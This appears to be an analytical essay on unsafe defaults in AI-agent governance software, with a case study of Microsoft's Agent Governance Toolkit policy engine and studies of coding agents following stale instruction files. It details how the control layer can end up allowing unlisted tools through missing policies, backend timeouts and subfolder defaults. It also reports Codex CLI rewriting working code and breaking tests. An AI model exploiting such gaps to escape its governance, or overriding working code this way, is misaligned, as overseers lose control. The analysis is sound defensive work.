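De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) that five coding agents made between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. Among merged bug fixes, the share was about 77%. This is a concern for unsafe defaults, because a developer who asks an agent to correct one would probably label the change a fix.

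Documentation that an agent skips tends to stay out of date. When an agent changed a file without updating the documentation, a later pull request changed that file together with some documentation within 90 days in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change had included documentation. Some of this difference comes from the habits of different projects, but the gap within the same repository was still about 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (3 to 35 points).

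The measure is crude, as De Michele and Tantithamthavorn acknowledge. Many changes need no new documentation, and an unrelated changelog edit counts as documentation. They also had no comparable data on human developers, so the 63.2% is not evidence that agents are more careless than people. Two thirds of the pull requests came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, in versions that are now more than a year old.

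In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) studied files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which tell a coding agent how a project is organised. The agent loads these files at the start of every session. They collected 3,602 of the files and checked whether statements about where folders and files are, and about which parts of the code may import which others, matched the code.

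An estimated 2.2% of the 41,090 statements about location were wrong. The import rules matched the code much less often. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian could check, at least 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One project banned a standard data-handling library from its business code when that code already had 107 imports of it, and the number was the same at the end of the study.

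The code had never followed most of these rules. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. Ghimire and Damian think the teams were describing the architecture they wanted, often while migrating from one library to another. A few files explained this, but most stated the rule as if the code already followed it.

This is an important addition to the older work, because "drift" implies that the document and the code once matched. The table's first row has the same problem, since a record of "deny" beside code that allows may mean that the code changed or that the developers recorded an aim they never implemented.

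A stated safety posture can also be an aspiration. A team may write "fails closed" while it is still building the parts that would make this true, or without having checked every case where a default decides the outcome. For import rules, Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change, which would work equally well for safety claims. A team could write, for instance, that its engine denies on every error, still allows unlisted tools, and will deny those tools from the next major version.

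### A faithful record of an unsafe default

All the checks in these studies compare code with a document, so an unsafe default passes if the developers documented it accurately and implemented it correctly.

In the fourth version in the table, the record, the tutorial and the code all allow an unlisted call. A reviewer who compares the code with the design finds no violation, and Tan and colleagues' software finds no missing names. A language model that looks for violations of ADRs should also find nothing, since the code does what the ADR prescribes. Schellander, following earlier authors, calls this agreement convergence, and it is the best result a conformance check can give.

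Perry and Wolf wanted an architectural specification to let people check how consistent the architecture is with the requirements, meaning what users need from the system, as well as with the more detailed design. A public safety promise works much like a requirement. A posture conflict is therefore an inconsistency between the requirements and the design, and it can exist even if the programmers made no mistakes.

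Repairing drift can create a posture conflict. Ghimire and Damian mention an earlier industrial study in which architects often responded to violations by changing the model instead of the code. Suppose a team finds that its record denies unlisted calls while its code allows them. Editing the record is quick and breaks nobody's agent, so the team changes "deny" to "allow". This removes the drift, and a conformance check that used to fail now passes. But the engine still allows the calls, the promise to users is still false, and the project has lost the one document that contradicted the code.

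Some of the findings about drift probably apply to posture conflicts as well. Outdated references last for years because nothing breaks when a page becomes false, and posture conflicts are even harder to notice because drift detectors don't catch them. Developers blamed neglected documentation on pressure to deliver features, and that pressure would also discourage anyone from checking old decision records against a new launch post. Since some import rules were broken from the first day, many posture conflicts may also be as old as the documents themselves. These are inferences, because none of these researchers looked for posture conflicts.

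The figures for outdated references (28.9% of popular projects) and for import rules broken from the start (18%) come from checks of names and imports. They can't be used to estimate how many agent governance projects have a default that contradicts their promises.

The two problems also start differently. Drift requires a change to the code or the plan, so a project that settles down should produce less of it. Li and colleagues did find that discussions of erosion in Nova and Neutron became rarer between 2014 and 2018. A posture conflict can appear without any technical change, so a stable codebase doesn't prevent it. For example, somebody might shorten "blocks actions that match a deny rule" to "blocks unauthorised actions" on the download page.

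Revising the documents with every code change would prevent drift, but it would only record an unsafe default accurately, not remove it. Writing down the reasons for each decision, which the developers in the 2024 survey valued most, is more promising. Readers can then see, as Nygard hoped, when a reason such as a two-week trial no longer applies.

A developer who notices a posture conflict has an incentive not to fix the code. If the developer corrects only the code, so that the engine denies unlisted calls as promised, the code no longer matches the record, which counts as drift in the loose sense of the word. If a conformance test covers the old default, the corrected engine will also fail that test.

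## Case study: the policy engine of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is useful for studying posture conflicts because its developers have published both a firm promise about failures and a detailed specification of the engine's defaults. The two agree on crashes and broken policy files, but they conflict when an external rule system stops responding or a folder's policy omits its default action. In both cases, the specification can require the engine to allow an action that a reader of the promise would expect it to block.

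The evidence is the text of the documents, so any statement about how the software behaves at runtime is an inference. The text is also an imperfect guide to the code. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, version 3.6.0 of 12 May 2026 added an operator called `NOT_IN`, but the specification, dated 16 May, doesn't include it among the nine operators it lists.

### The promise to fail closed

ADR 0013 requires the engine to deny an action whenever an evaluation error occurs, and the engine has no setting to make it fail open. Examples of such errors in the document are a malformed description of the call, a timeout in an external rule system, an invalid search pattern and any exception that no other part of the program has caught. The developers conclude that when a check passes, operators can trust that the engine evaluated the rules.

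The draft specification of 16 May 2026 requires every implementation to fail closed. Under section 16.1, the engine must deny an action if an unhandled exception occurs, and must not allow one when it "cannot determine whether the action is permitted". In section 22.4, Microsoft warns implementers never to change the default to fail-open.

ADR 0013 is dated 10 April 2026, but the developers probably wrote it later, because the release notes for version 3.6.0 describe ADRs 0001 to 0025 as retroactive. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), on merging policies from different folders, has the same date and treats folder-level policies as an existing feature. But Siddique's *Proposal* (2026) didn't suggest adding that feature until 23 April. The team therefore seems to have written the records and the specification within a few weeks of each other, so a forgotten old record doesn't explain the contradictions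 between them.

### Outcomes in the seven conditions

The May draft gives an outcome for each of the seven conditions in which a default can decide:

| Condition | Outcome in the draft of 16 May 2026 | Section |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | allow, unless the policy file sets another default | 3.2 |
| Nobody has loaded a policy | allow | 7.3 |
| The engine cannot parse a policy | deny | 16.1 |
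| A rule names a field that the call lacks | the condition is false, and the engine tries the next rule | 5.2 |
| The evaluator throws an exception | deny | 16.1 |
| Every external rule system returns an error | the default action, although section 16.1 lists backend errors among those to deny | 14.3 |
| The allowlist is empty | all tools permitted | 8.2 |

Only parsing errors and exceptions lead to a denial regardless of the default the operator has set. The engine blocks every call if the operator's only policy file contains a syntax error, but blocks none if the file is in the wrong folder. Microsoft argues in ADR 0013 that people notice a wrongful denial sooner than a wrongful permission, and this argument applies equally well to the misplaced file.

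Even so, allowing unlisted tools doesn't strictly contradict ADR 0013, which is about errors. The allow default is harder to reconcile with the second half of section 16.1, because an engine without any policy has no basis for determining whether an action is permitted. An implementer could answer that section 7.3 settles this by permitting all such actions. That is probably the better reading, since both sections are binding.

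A policy file can also load properly and still leave the default at allow. Every field is optional, so a file that contains only a name is valid. Section 19.3 requires software to silently ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so that old versions can read newer files. If an operator typed `default` instead of `defaults` above the line that denies unlisted tools, the engine would presumably drop the setting without a warning and allow those tools.

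The allowlist belongs to `GovernancePolicy`, a separate settings object for adapters, the code that connects the engine to particular agent frameworks. An empty `allowed_tools` list permits every tool, but in the same table of settings, a `max_tool_calls` value of 0 disables tool calls. An operator who generalizes from the second setting will wrongly expect an empty list to block every tool.

Microsoft also specifies how to check whether one policy is stricter than another. In the May draft, this check leaves out the allowlist. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a companion draft, includes the allowlist and treats a policy with fewer allowed tools as stricter. If a programmer implements this by counting the entries, an empty list will rank as the strictest, although it permits everything.

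The companion draft has a similar mix of posture and defaults. One of its design principles is that any evaluation error must lead to a denial, "never silent permission", but an adapter that has no policy evaluator treats that part of the check as passed. An adapter that nobody has configured isn't wholly unrestricted, however, because it stops the agent after 10 tool calls. (The draft has the date 28 July 2025, but the release notes list it among the specifications that Microsoft published with version 3.6.0 in May 2026.)

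### Missing and mistyped fields

Under section 5.2 of the May draft, a missing field must not cause an error, so the fail-closed rule does not apply to missing fields. If a deny rule checks a field that is missing, a call the rule was meant to stop moves on to the next rule and may be allowed by default.

Microsoft's first tutorial, for example, connects the engine to an agent through a component that describes each incoming message. The description has five fields: the agent, the message, a timestamp, whether the response is streamed, and the number of messages. It doesn't include the tool's name, so going by the tutorial, a policy rule that blocks `execute_code` by name could never match at that point. Another component, with its own list of denied tools, would have to stop the call. The actual code may supply more fields than the tutorial mentions.

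Section 5.3 covers fields of the wrong type, such as text where a rule expects a number. Each implementation may choose the outcome, as long as it doesn't raise an unhandled exception, so one conforming implementation could allow a call that another denies. ADR 0013's first example of an error that should lead to a denial is a malformed description, but under sections 5.2 and 5.3, two obvious kinds of malformed description don't count as errors.

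Tolerating missing fields is practical because agent frameworks differ in what they report. If a missing field caused a denial, a policy with a rule about confidence would block every call from a framework that supplies no confidence score. XACML deals with this by letting policy authors mark a value as mandatory. A condition in Microsoft's draft consists only of a field, an operator and a value, so its author cannot mark the field as mandatory.

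### When external rule systems return errors

The toolkit originally supported only its own rule files. Many companies already had rules in Open Policy Agent (OPA) or Cedar, so the developers added a common interface for external systems, which they call backends. They recorded it in Microsoft's *ADR 0015* (2026), an accepted record dated 16 May. A backend receives the description of a call and returns a result with one field for the decision and another for an error message. The toolkit uses the decision from the first result without an error.

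ADR 0015 doesn't cover the case in which every backend fails, but section 14.3 of the specification, from the same day, does. It says the engine must skip each backend that returns an error and must apply the default action if they all do. However, section 16.1 lists "errors communicating with external backends" among the problems that lead to a denial. Section 20.1 requires a conforming implementation to follow both sections, which looks impossible if the default is allow.

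On a charitable reading, the two sections are compatible because section 16.1 applies to a backend that crashes and section 14.3 to a backend that reports a failure. Section 16.1 opens with unhandled exceptions, and a backend that notices its own timeout and fills in the error field has handled the problem. ADR 0015 supports this reading by treating an error as one of the ordinary results a backend can return. So does the decision part of ADR 0013, where the developers also write of "any unhandled exception".

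The rest of section 16.1 fits the charitable reading less well. Suppose a company keeps its rules about payments only in OPA, and the OPA server doesn't respond. The engine's own rules don't cover payments, so it can't determine whether a payment is permitted. Under section 16.1 it must not allow one, whether the backend crashed or returned an error message.

ADR 0013 is a bigger obstacle to the charitable reading. In it, Microsoft gives a backend timeout as an example of an error, applies the decision "uniformly" to external backends, and expects a misconfigured backend to block legitimate actions until somebody fixes it. But on the charitable reading, a misconfigured backend that reports its errors would block nothing if the default were allow.

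Under the charitable reading, the fail-closed rule would also rarely apply. Microsoft's *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* explains that the toolkit's built-in backends return an error instead of raising an exception on a timeout, an invalid policy or an unreachable server. These are the most likely ways for a backend to fail, and on this reading section 16.1 would cover none of them. The charitable reading therefore removes the contradiction within the specification but makes its conflict with ADR 0013 clearer.

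The same tutorial suggests that operators migrating from the toolkit's own rule files to OPA run both for a while, then remove the files "and let OPA handle everything". The tutorial's OPA policies begin with the line `default allow = false`, so they deny unlisted tools. But once the engine has no policy files of its own, section 7.3 requires its default to be allow. If the OPA server doesn't answer within the time limit, which is 5 seconds unless the operator changes it, section 14.3 makes the engine use that default. The engine would then allow the call even though the only policy in use denies by default.

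The running software may not behave this way. In the tutorial's summary of the evaluation order, the first backend to return a decision determines the result, with no exception for errors. If the code works like that, and a failed backend's result has "deny" in its decision field, the engine would block the call. An operator can avoid depending on this by keeping one policy file that defaults to deny, since under section 14.3 the engine would then deny the call during an outage.

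### A subfolder that omits its defaults

Large companies often keep many projects in one code repository, and the projects need different rules. Siddique gives the example of a billing service that needs strict controls on personal data and a documentation project that mostly needs web search. The proposed solution is a policy file in each folder. The engine starts in the folder where the agent is acting, collects the policy files from there up to the root (the repository's top folder), and merges them.

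Suppose the root policy allows web search and denies everything else:

```yaml
name: company
rules:
  - name: allow-search
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: web_search}
    action: allow
defaults:
  action: deny
```

The billing team wants to make sure that no agent exports customer data, so it adds a policy with one rule to its own folder:

```yaml
name: billing
rules:
  - name: block-export
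    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: export_customers}
    action: deny
```

The engine merges the two rules into one list. Section 11.3 of the May draft requires it to take the defaults from the most specific policy, which is the billing team's. That policy has no defaults, so the engine uses those in section 3.2, where the default action is "allow".

| Tool | Elsewhere in the repository | In the billing folder |
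|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | allow (root rule) | allow (root rule) |
| `export_customers` | deny (root default) | deny (billing rule) |
| `delete_backups` | deny (root default) | allow (section 3.2 default) |

The billing team only added a rule blocking `export_customers`, which the root policy already blocked. Yet agents in the billing folder may now use every tool that neither file mentions. Any numerical limits in the root policy's defaults would also be replaced. For example, a root limit of 5 tool calls would become 10 in the billing folder, the value in section 3.2.

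Under section 11.3, the defaults come from the "most specific (last)" policy in the chain, and sections 7.3 and 18.1 repeat the rule without an exception for omitted defaults. The code might still take the defaults from the last policy that states any, which would be more sensible and would keep the root's deny. The result in the table is therefore an inference until somebody runs the example.

The rule may be an oversight. Siddique compared six existing systems, including two that handle omissions more safely. EditorConfig, a standard for text-editor settings, merges one property at a time, so a setting that the subfolder leaves out keeps its value from the folders above. In Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for cloud resources, the most restrictive policy applies. The proposal adopts the "security-first patterns" for rules but never addresses defaults. Its merge function returns only a list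 of rules, and none of its four sample policy files has a `defaults` section. A team that used the samples as a model would naturally leave the section out.

ADR 0014 was supposed to stop subfolders from loosening the root policy, but it covers only deny rules. If a subfolder's rule has the same name as a root deny rule and is marked as an override, the engine discards the subfolder's rule and logs a warning. ADR 0014 doesn't protect the default, because the default has no name to reuse and isn't in the list of rules that the engine merges. The draft also doesn't require a warning when a subfolder changes the default.

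Although this protection is narrow, Microsoft tells organisations that they can set security boundaries at the root "with confidence that no subdirectory policy can weaken them". A root default of deny is a security boundary in any ordinary sense, and probably the most important one, because it covers tools that policy writers did not anticipate. This is a posture conflict between ADR 0014 and section 11.3.

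The conclusion is also too broad because a subfolder policy with the line `inherit: false` excludes all the policies above it, including their deny rules. In Siddique's example, this lets an agent in a sandbox folder run shell commands that the root policy denies. Somebody has to write that line, so a reviewer can see it and question it, whereas a missing `defaults` section leaves no line to question.

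As the draft is written, a root policy can close the gap by stating its default as a rule. A lowest-priority deny rule that matches every tool name would have the same effect as a default of deny. Subfolders would inherit the rule, and ADR 0014 would protect it from being overridden by name.

### Binding defaults and backward compatibility

In the May draft, Microsoft marks the allow default as binding on every implementation, along with the rules on missing fields, empty allowlists, failed backends and inherited defaults. Operators can still choose deny by adding a line to their policy, but an implementation that denies actions when nobody has loaded a policy violates section 7.3.

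Some features that would help a cautious operator are optional, including a method that warns about contradictory settings and a component that compares a tool's contents with a registered fingerprint. In strict mode, this component blocks any tool without a registered fingerprint. Implementations may omit it even though they must include the default that allows unknown tools.

The specification gives reasons why the engine fails closed and why subfolders can't override deny rules, but none for the allow default. None of the 29 decisions that Microsoft listed in June 2026 has a title about that default. A new maintainer has no record that shows whether anyone chose it deliberately.

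They do give a reason for a related default, the strategy the engine uses when policies that apply to the same action disagree. Under "deny overrides", any deny wins. Under "priority first match", the decision with the highest priority wins, whether it allows or denies. If one policy allows an action with priority 50 and another denies it with priority 10, the engine denies the action under deny overrides and allows it under priority first match.

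Microsoft describes deny overrides as the safest strategy but makes priority first match the default because this "preserves backward compatibility". The concern is legitimate, since changing the default would make existing policies give different results even though nobody had edited them. But that doesn't make the default a good one for new users, who have no old policies to protect and still get the less safe strategy. Microsoft recommends deny overrides for most enterprise deployments in the first tutorial, so many new users would have to change the setting to follow its advice.

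Microsoft's *ADR 0011* (2026), which the developers proposed on 29 April, contains a fuller argument about compatibility, concerning what users see when the toolkit blocks something. The developers had found that one of their older methods could reveal a policy's internal details. For instance, a rule that blocked social security numbers returned a message containing the exact pattern it searched for, and an application might show that message to its users.

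ADR 0011 adds a new kind of result with a safe public message, and keeps the old methods and their messages unchanged while users migrate. It describes replacing the old methods as cleaner, but rejects this as "too costly for existing hosts, adapters, and tests". The leak therefore remains for anyone who calls the old methods and passes on their messages. ADR 0011 doesn't change how policy rules are evaluated or discuss the allow default, but switching that default would cause similar disruption for existing users.

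The developers are evidently willing to inconvenience users with incompatible changes when they see enough benefit. In version 4.0.0, released on 1 June 2026, they combined 45 Python packages into 5 and labelled this a breaking change, though they kept the old package names as redirects.

### What the maintainers disclose

The maintainers disclose the allow default. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if nobody has loaded a policy, "all actions pass through ungoverned". In its example, a developer connects the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, and the dashboard shows the agent as governed although the engine enforces no rules. The maintainers credit Periculo, an outside group that tested the toolkit as an attacker would, with identifying this risk.

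Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, which summarizes how someone could attack or misuse the software, gives the same warning. It lists unsafe defaults among the threats to policies and configuration files, and recommends denying high-risk tools by default. It also warns of policies that are valid but too permissive, which describes the billing example fairly well, although the threat model doesn't mention inheritance.

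The maintainers could reasonably argue that the toolkit is for developers, who can be expected to load and test a policy. They also provide the commands `agt audit` and `agt doctor`, which check whether policies are loaded and flag permissive defaults. They regard denial on runtime errors as correct and present the missing policy as an initialization problem.

This is a fair defence of the default for a missing policy. ADR 0013 covers errors, the maintainers have disclosed the exception, and a user who reads both pages won't be misled. The default is still risky, but it isn't a clear case of an unsafe default.

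Their main remedy has a gap, though. Microsoft advises operators to use "strict mode (deny-by-default)" in production. The May draft defines no such mode for the policy engine, so an operator working from the specification would set the default to deny in a policy file. If the engine then failed to find the file, it wouldn't find the setting either, and section 7.3 would require it to allow everything. The maintainers were also working on a warning at startup when no policies are loaded, which would address this more directly. (The limitations page has no date, but it refers to version 4.0 as a future release, so the maintainers probably wrote at least part of it before June 2026.)

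The defence doesn't apply to failed backends or inherited defaults. Neither the limitations page nor the threat model mentions them, and the behaviour described in each case contradicts a specific assurance in an accepted decision record. An operator who read ADR 0013 and ADR 0014 would have good reason to believe that the engine denies actions during a backend outage and that a subfolder can't weaken the root policy. If the software follows the May draft, both beliefs are false whenever the default is allow.

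### Later versions

The draft of 16 May 2026 is the latest version of the specification on the project's documentation site. The site's *Changelog* contains only a notice that documentation is coming soon, so it can't be used to trace changes to individual clauses. In the release notes from version 3.7.0 on 18 May to version 4.1.0 on 9 June, Microsoft lists no change to the allow default, the handling of failed backends or the merging of defaults. But version 4.0.0 included more than 15 security fixes, and the developers describe some of them only in general terms, such as closing "authorization bypasses", so the code could have changed in ways that the notes don't cover.

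The new policy layer for version 5.0 also denies on runtime errors, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, but a sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial for it starts with the default set to allow. The toolkit will still merge folder policies before they reach the new layer, as *Agent Governance Toolkit* explains, so replacing the engine won't by itself determine which default a subfolder inherits.

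## Does writing a default down make it harder to change?

Microsoft's allow default appears in a binding specification, a tutorial and several sample policies. To reverse it, a maintainer would have to edit all of these as well as the code. That might take a few days, which wouldn't be enough to keep an unsafe default in place for long. The more serious worry is entrenchment, which happens when a decision becomes harder to change after somebody has recorded it and other people have relied on it.

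The argument that records entrench unsafe defaults has four premises:

1. People and coding agents build from what documents show.
2. Once they have built on a default, it costs more to change.
3. The people who would pay for a change are not the people at risk without one.
4. Maintainers are less likely to reconsider a decision after somebody has written it down.

Even if all four premises are true, the document may not be what makes the default hard to change, because users can come to depend on software without reading about it. So it also matters whether each premise would be equally true of an undocumented default.

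### Flawed tutorials and copied code

Programmers do copy unsafe examples. For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues searched Google for six phrases, such as "php search form", and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained a security flaw. Six let an attacker insert database commands through a form field (SQL injection), and three let an attacker plant a script in a page that other people view.

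The researchers then turned the flawed code into search patterns that ignore variable names but keep the structure, and ran these over 64,415 GitHub projects written in PHP, a language for websites. They checked the 820 matches by hand and counted 117 vulnerabilities, 8 of which were copies of code from a single SQL tutorial on the first page of Google's results.

The 8 copies are the strongest part of this evidence. The other 109 flaws only resemble tutorial code, and some of the patterns cover just two or three lines that put a visitor's input into a query and run it, which a beginner could easily write without help. There may have been more than 8 copies, though, because the search missed any in which the programmer had added a line in the middle.

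All 8 copies were in little-known projects with at most three GitHub stars. The 6,314 projects with ten or more stars contained only 2 of the 117 flaws. Unruh and colleagues suggest that better-known projects had moved to newer database functions that prevent the classic attack.

A permissive default might spread further than a SQL injection flaw. Reviewers know to look for SQL injection, but even a careful reviewer might see no reason to object to `default_action: allow`, because it is a valid setting that the tool's makers use in their own examples.

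### Coding agents and their instruction files

Much new code now comes from coding agents, and the instruction files they read, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, rarely cover security. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 repositories and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Only 14.8% of the sample, about 49 files, mentioned security, compared with 75.9% that described how to run tests. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites an even lower figure from a study of 12,110 rule files for the Cursor coding tool, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. (That is a share of instructions, so it can't be compared directly with a share of files.)

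An agent writing a policy file will therefore usually find nothing about defaults in its instructions. It has to rely on the existing code, the tool's documentation or its training, and it could easily copy the default from a sample policy.

When an instruction file does cover something, agents usually follow it, even when the existing code does otherwise. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages when every module used `logging`. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%.

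Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the code and the outdated file in 79 of its 80 final replies, but it treated the code as wrong. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives the two sources. The agent's software inserts the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of the agent. The same training leads models to rank a stale line in an instruction file above the code.

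The result suggests that if a maintainer corrects an unsafe default in the code but forgets the instruction file, the next coding agent may write new code to the old default, or even restore it. But if the explanation is right, the result doesn't necessarily extend to decision records and specifications. Unless the instruction file refers to them, an agent opens these with the same tool it uses for code, so they should rank no higher than code. The conventions in the experiment were also mostly matters of style. On questions about money and configuration, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices, so agents may be less likely to follow it on a setting with serious consequences.

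Agents also use an instruction only when they need it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from real projects in 732 runs. One was a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs, because they were trying to run the tests and the file supplied a command. They never used an outdated line about where some code was, because no task required going there.

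Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that agents build from documents than the tutorial study provides that people do. None of them tested a policy engine's default.

### Sample policies for the toolkit

Microsoft's policy engine tutorial includes a Python example of a policy named `production_safety`, with the description "Safe production policy" and a default action of allow. Its only rule blocks `execute_code`, so an agent under this policy could run shell commands or delete backups. Microsoft later suggests the deny-overrides strategy for users who want a "default-allow posture with hard deny guardrails", and adds that this is the safest choice for most enterprises. The remark is probably about the strategy, but a reader could easily take it as advice to keep the default at allow.

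The tutorial's `strict.yaml` sets the default to deny, but the engine would use that default only for calls without a tool name. The file's lowest-priority rule logs calls that have a tool name and doesn't block them, so a call to `delete_backups` would go ahead if it stayed within the policy's numerical limits. A developer who copies the file for its deny default will only get a log of the unlisted tools that ran.

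The quick-start policy in mosiddi's introduction to the toolkit also has a reassuring name, `production-policy`, and allows actions by default. Its `block-destructive` rule denies actions of the types "drop", "delete" and "truncate".

Other developers have published samples with the same default. *Governance with the Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide by an outside developer, sets the default to allow in both its policy file and its Python code. The AI Wire's *Pairing the Agent Framework Harness with the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) summarises a sample in which an agent may read files but not change them. The policy denies four tools that write, replace or delete files, and allows everything else.

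Microsoft itself has published at least one counterexample. The sample policy in its *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) sets the default to deny and allows only listed tools.

| Sample policy | Default action | What happens to an unlisted tool |
|---|---|---|
| `production_safety` (Microsoft) | allow | it runs |
| `strict.yaml` (Microsoft) | deny | it runs, and the engine logs it |
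| `production-policy` (mosiddi) | allow | it runs |
| MCP policy for .NET (Microsoft) | deny | the engine blocks it |
| `multi-agent-maf-policy` (*Governance with the Agent Governance Toolkit*) | allow | it runs |
| read-only file agent (The AI Wire) | allow | it runs |

The guide's rule against destructive actions is called `block-destructive-actions`. Its list begins with "drop", "delete" and "truncate", in the same order as mosiddi's, then adds "rm" and "shutdown". The outside developers may have copied Microsoft, but the shared wording doesn't prove it. Both rules could be based on some other example, or a coding assistant trained on many such rules could have written either one.

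Even if the developer copied the rule, they may have chosen the default deliberately. The guide's code gives the agent ungoverned tools if the policy file is missing or the toolkit isn't installed. A developer who adds a fallback like that evidently wants the agent to keep working, and might have made "allow" the default even without an example to copy.

According to The AI Wire, the developer of the read-only sample recommends switching the default to deny in production, because an update could otherwise add a tool that runs by accident. This is sound advice, but people who copy the policy file won't necessarily copy the advice with it.

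Microsoft's warnings have the same weakness. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) ends with a disclaimer that its samples are illustrative and not meant as production-ready security configurations. The disclaimer is sensible, but it is in a different document from the policy that Microsoft describes as safe for production.

### Reliance and the cost of changing a default

Economists call it path dependence when early and perhaps accidental choices determine what people use later. Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew, so it survived long after the mechanical reasons for it had gone.

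W. Brian Arthur gave a mathematical version in 1989. In his model, each newcomer chooses between two technologies and gets a bonus from everybody who has already chosen the same one. Applied to defaults, suppose a developer values deny at *v*<sub>D</sub> and allow at *v*<sub>A</sub>, and gains *r* from each earlier project with the same default. If *n*<sub>A</sub> projects already use allow and *n*<sub>D</sub> use deny, the developer picks allow when

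*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>D</sub> > (*v*<sub>D</sub> − *v*<sub>A</sub>) / *r*

Suppose the developer prefers deny by 10 points, and each earlier project adds half a point to the default it chose. Once allow leads by more than 20 projects, this developer picks allow. So does everyone with the same or a weaker preference for deny, and the lead keeps growing.

For a policy engine, the bonus *r* would come from sample policies, plug-ins, forum answers and similar material that assumes a particular default. Documentation increases *r* because developers can't learn much from earlier projects that left nothing to read. In this model, writing a default down therefore helps lock it in.

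The comparison with keyboards is limited because a typist and an office have to agree on a layout, whereas any operator can set a policy engine to deny without asking other operators. Operators therefore probably gain little from making the same choice as others. Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the QWERTY story in 1990, arguing that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. A policy engine's default may likewise last for decades simply because it suits most of the people who use it.

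The work that operators have already done probably matters more. The operator of the agent with 40 tools wrote 6 deny rules and would need 34 allow rules if the default changed to deny. If each team needs 3 hours to rewrite and test its policy, the change would take 60 hours in total if 20 teams use the engine and 1,500 hours if 500 teams do.

The total work has increased, but that isn't a reason to keep the default. The number of teams exposed to the risk has grown by the same factor of 25, so if the change was worth 3 hours to an average team before, it still is. Future users also benefit without rewriting anything. The total matters mainly because a maintainer who makes the change will now get complaints from 500 teams instead of 20.

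Operators can develop this kind of reliance without any documents. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its developers promised. For instance, the designers of the programming language Go never specified the order in which a program reads the entries of a map, a basic data structure, but programmers wrote tests that depended on that order. From version 1, in 2012, the designers deliberately made the order unpredictable so that such code would fail early.

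An undocumented allow default would also become hard to change. An operator connects an agent, every tool works, and six months later a business process depends on a tool that no rule mentions. Switching the default to deny will then break that process, even if the operator has never heard of the default.

This is the best objection to the entrenchment argument, because it suggests that documents add little once a tool has many users. It is less convincing for a young project with few users, most of whom arrived through the tutorial. Documentation also changes what users can reasonably complain about. Maintainers can call a change a bug fix if users were relying on accidental behavior, but many projects would treat the same change to a published default as breaking and hold it for a major release.

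### Who pays for a change

When maintainers change a default from allow to deny, existing operators' agents immediately stop working until somebody writes the missing rules, and the operators know to blame the maintainers. If the default stays at allow, the people at risk include customers whose records an agent might delete and operators who haven't installed the tool yet. Hardly any of them will write to the maintainers, because most don't know the default exists.

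This is a common problem in security. The computer scientist Ross Anderson described a well-known case in 2001. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal unless the bank could show the customer was wrong. British banks could more easily make the customer bear the loss, and they became careless about fraud. According to Anderson, American banks spent less on security than European ones but spent it more effectively, because they would bear the losses.

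Microsoft's decision to keep a less safe conflict strategy as the toolkit's default, for the sake of backward compatibility, seems to fit the pattern.

The premise isn't true of everyone. A company that runs agents on its own data pays for any rewriting but also suffers if an agent deletes the data, so it has good reason to switch its own policies to deny. It can do this whatever the maintainers decide. The premise fits better when an operator handles other people's data, or when a developer who wants the agent to work can overrule a security officer who wants it contained.

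Documenting the default can lower or raise the risk. A clear warning lets operators protect themselves, for example by loading a policy that denies unlisted tools. But after an accident, it also lets maintainers reply that the operator should have read the warning, so maintainers may feel less pressure to change the default.

### Do maintainers reconsider what they have recorded?

People tend to stick with an existing arrangement even when changing it costs almost nothing. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed this in experiments published in 1988, and called it status quo bias. In one question, participants imagined they had inherited money and chose how to invest it. Some were told that most of the money was already in a particular investment, and that the taxes and fees for moving it would be insignificant. Participants chose an investment more often when the money was already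 in it.

This evidence is useful because nobody in the experiment had built anything on the old investment, so reliance can't explain the bias. But it doesn't show that writing a default down strengthens the bias, because a default is the status quo as soon as it is in the code, whether or not anybody has described it.

A record could still make a default harder to change, because a maintainer who sees "accepted" beside a decision may naturally assume that somebody weighed the alternatives. That may be wrong, since most ADRs get this status on the day someone creates them. AegisAgent's developers go further in ADR-0005, the record of their fail-closed defaults. Under the template's heading for when to revisit the decision, they wrote "No planned revisit". They describe the rule as a foundational invariant that they don't expect to change as the product grows.

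Recording a default without its reasons, as Microsoft's specification does with its allow default, may be the worst case, because a new maintainer can't check whether those reasons still apply.

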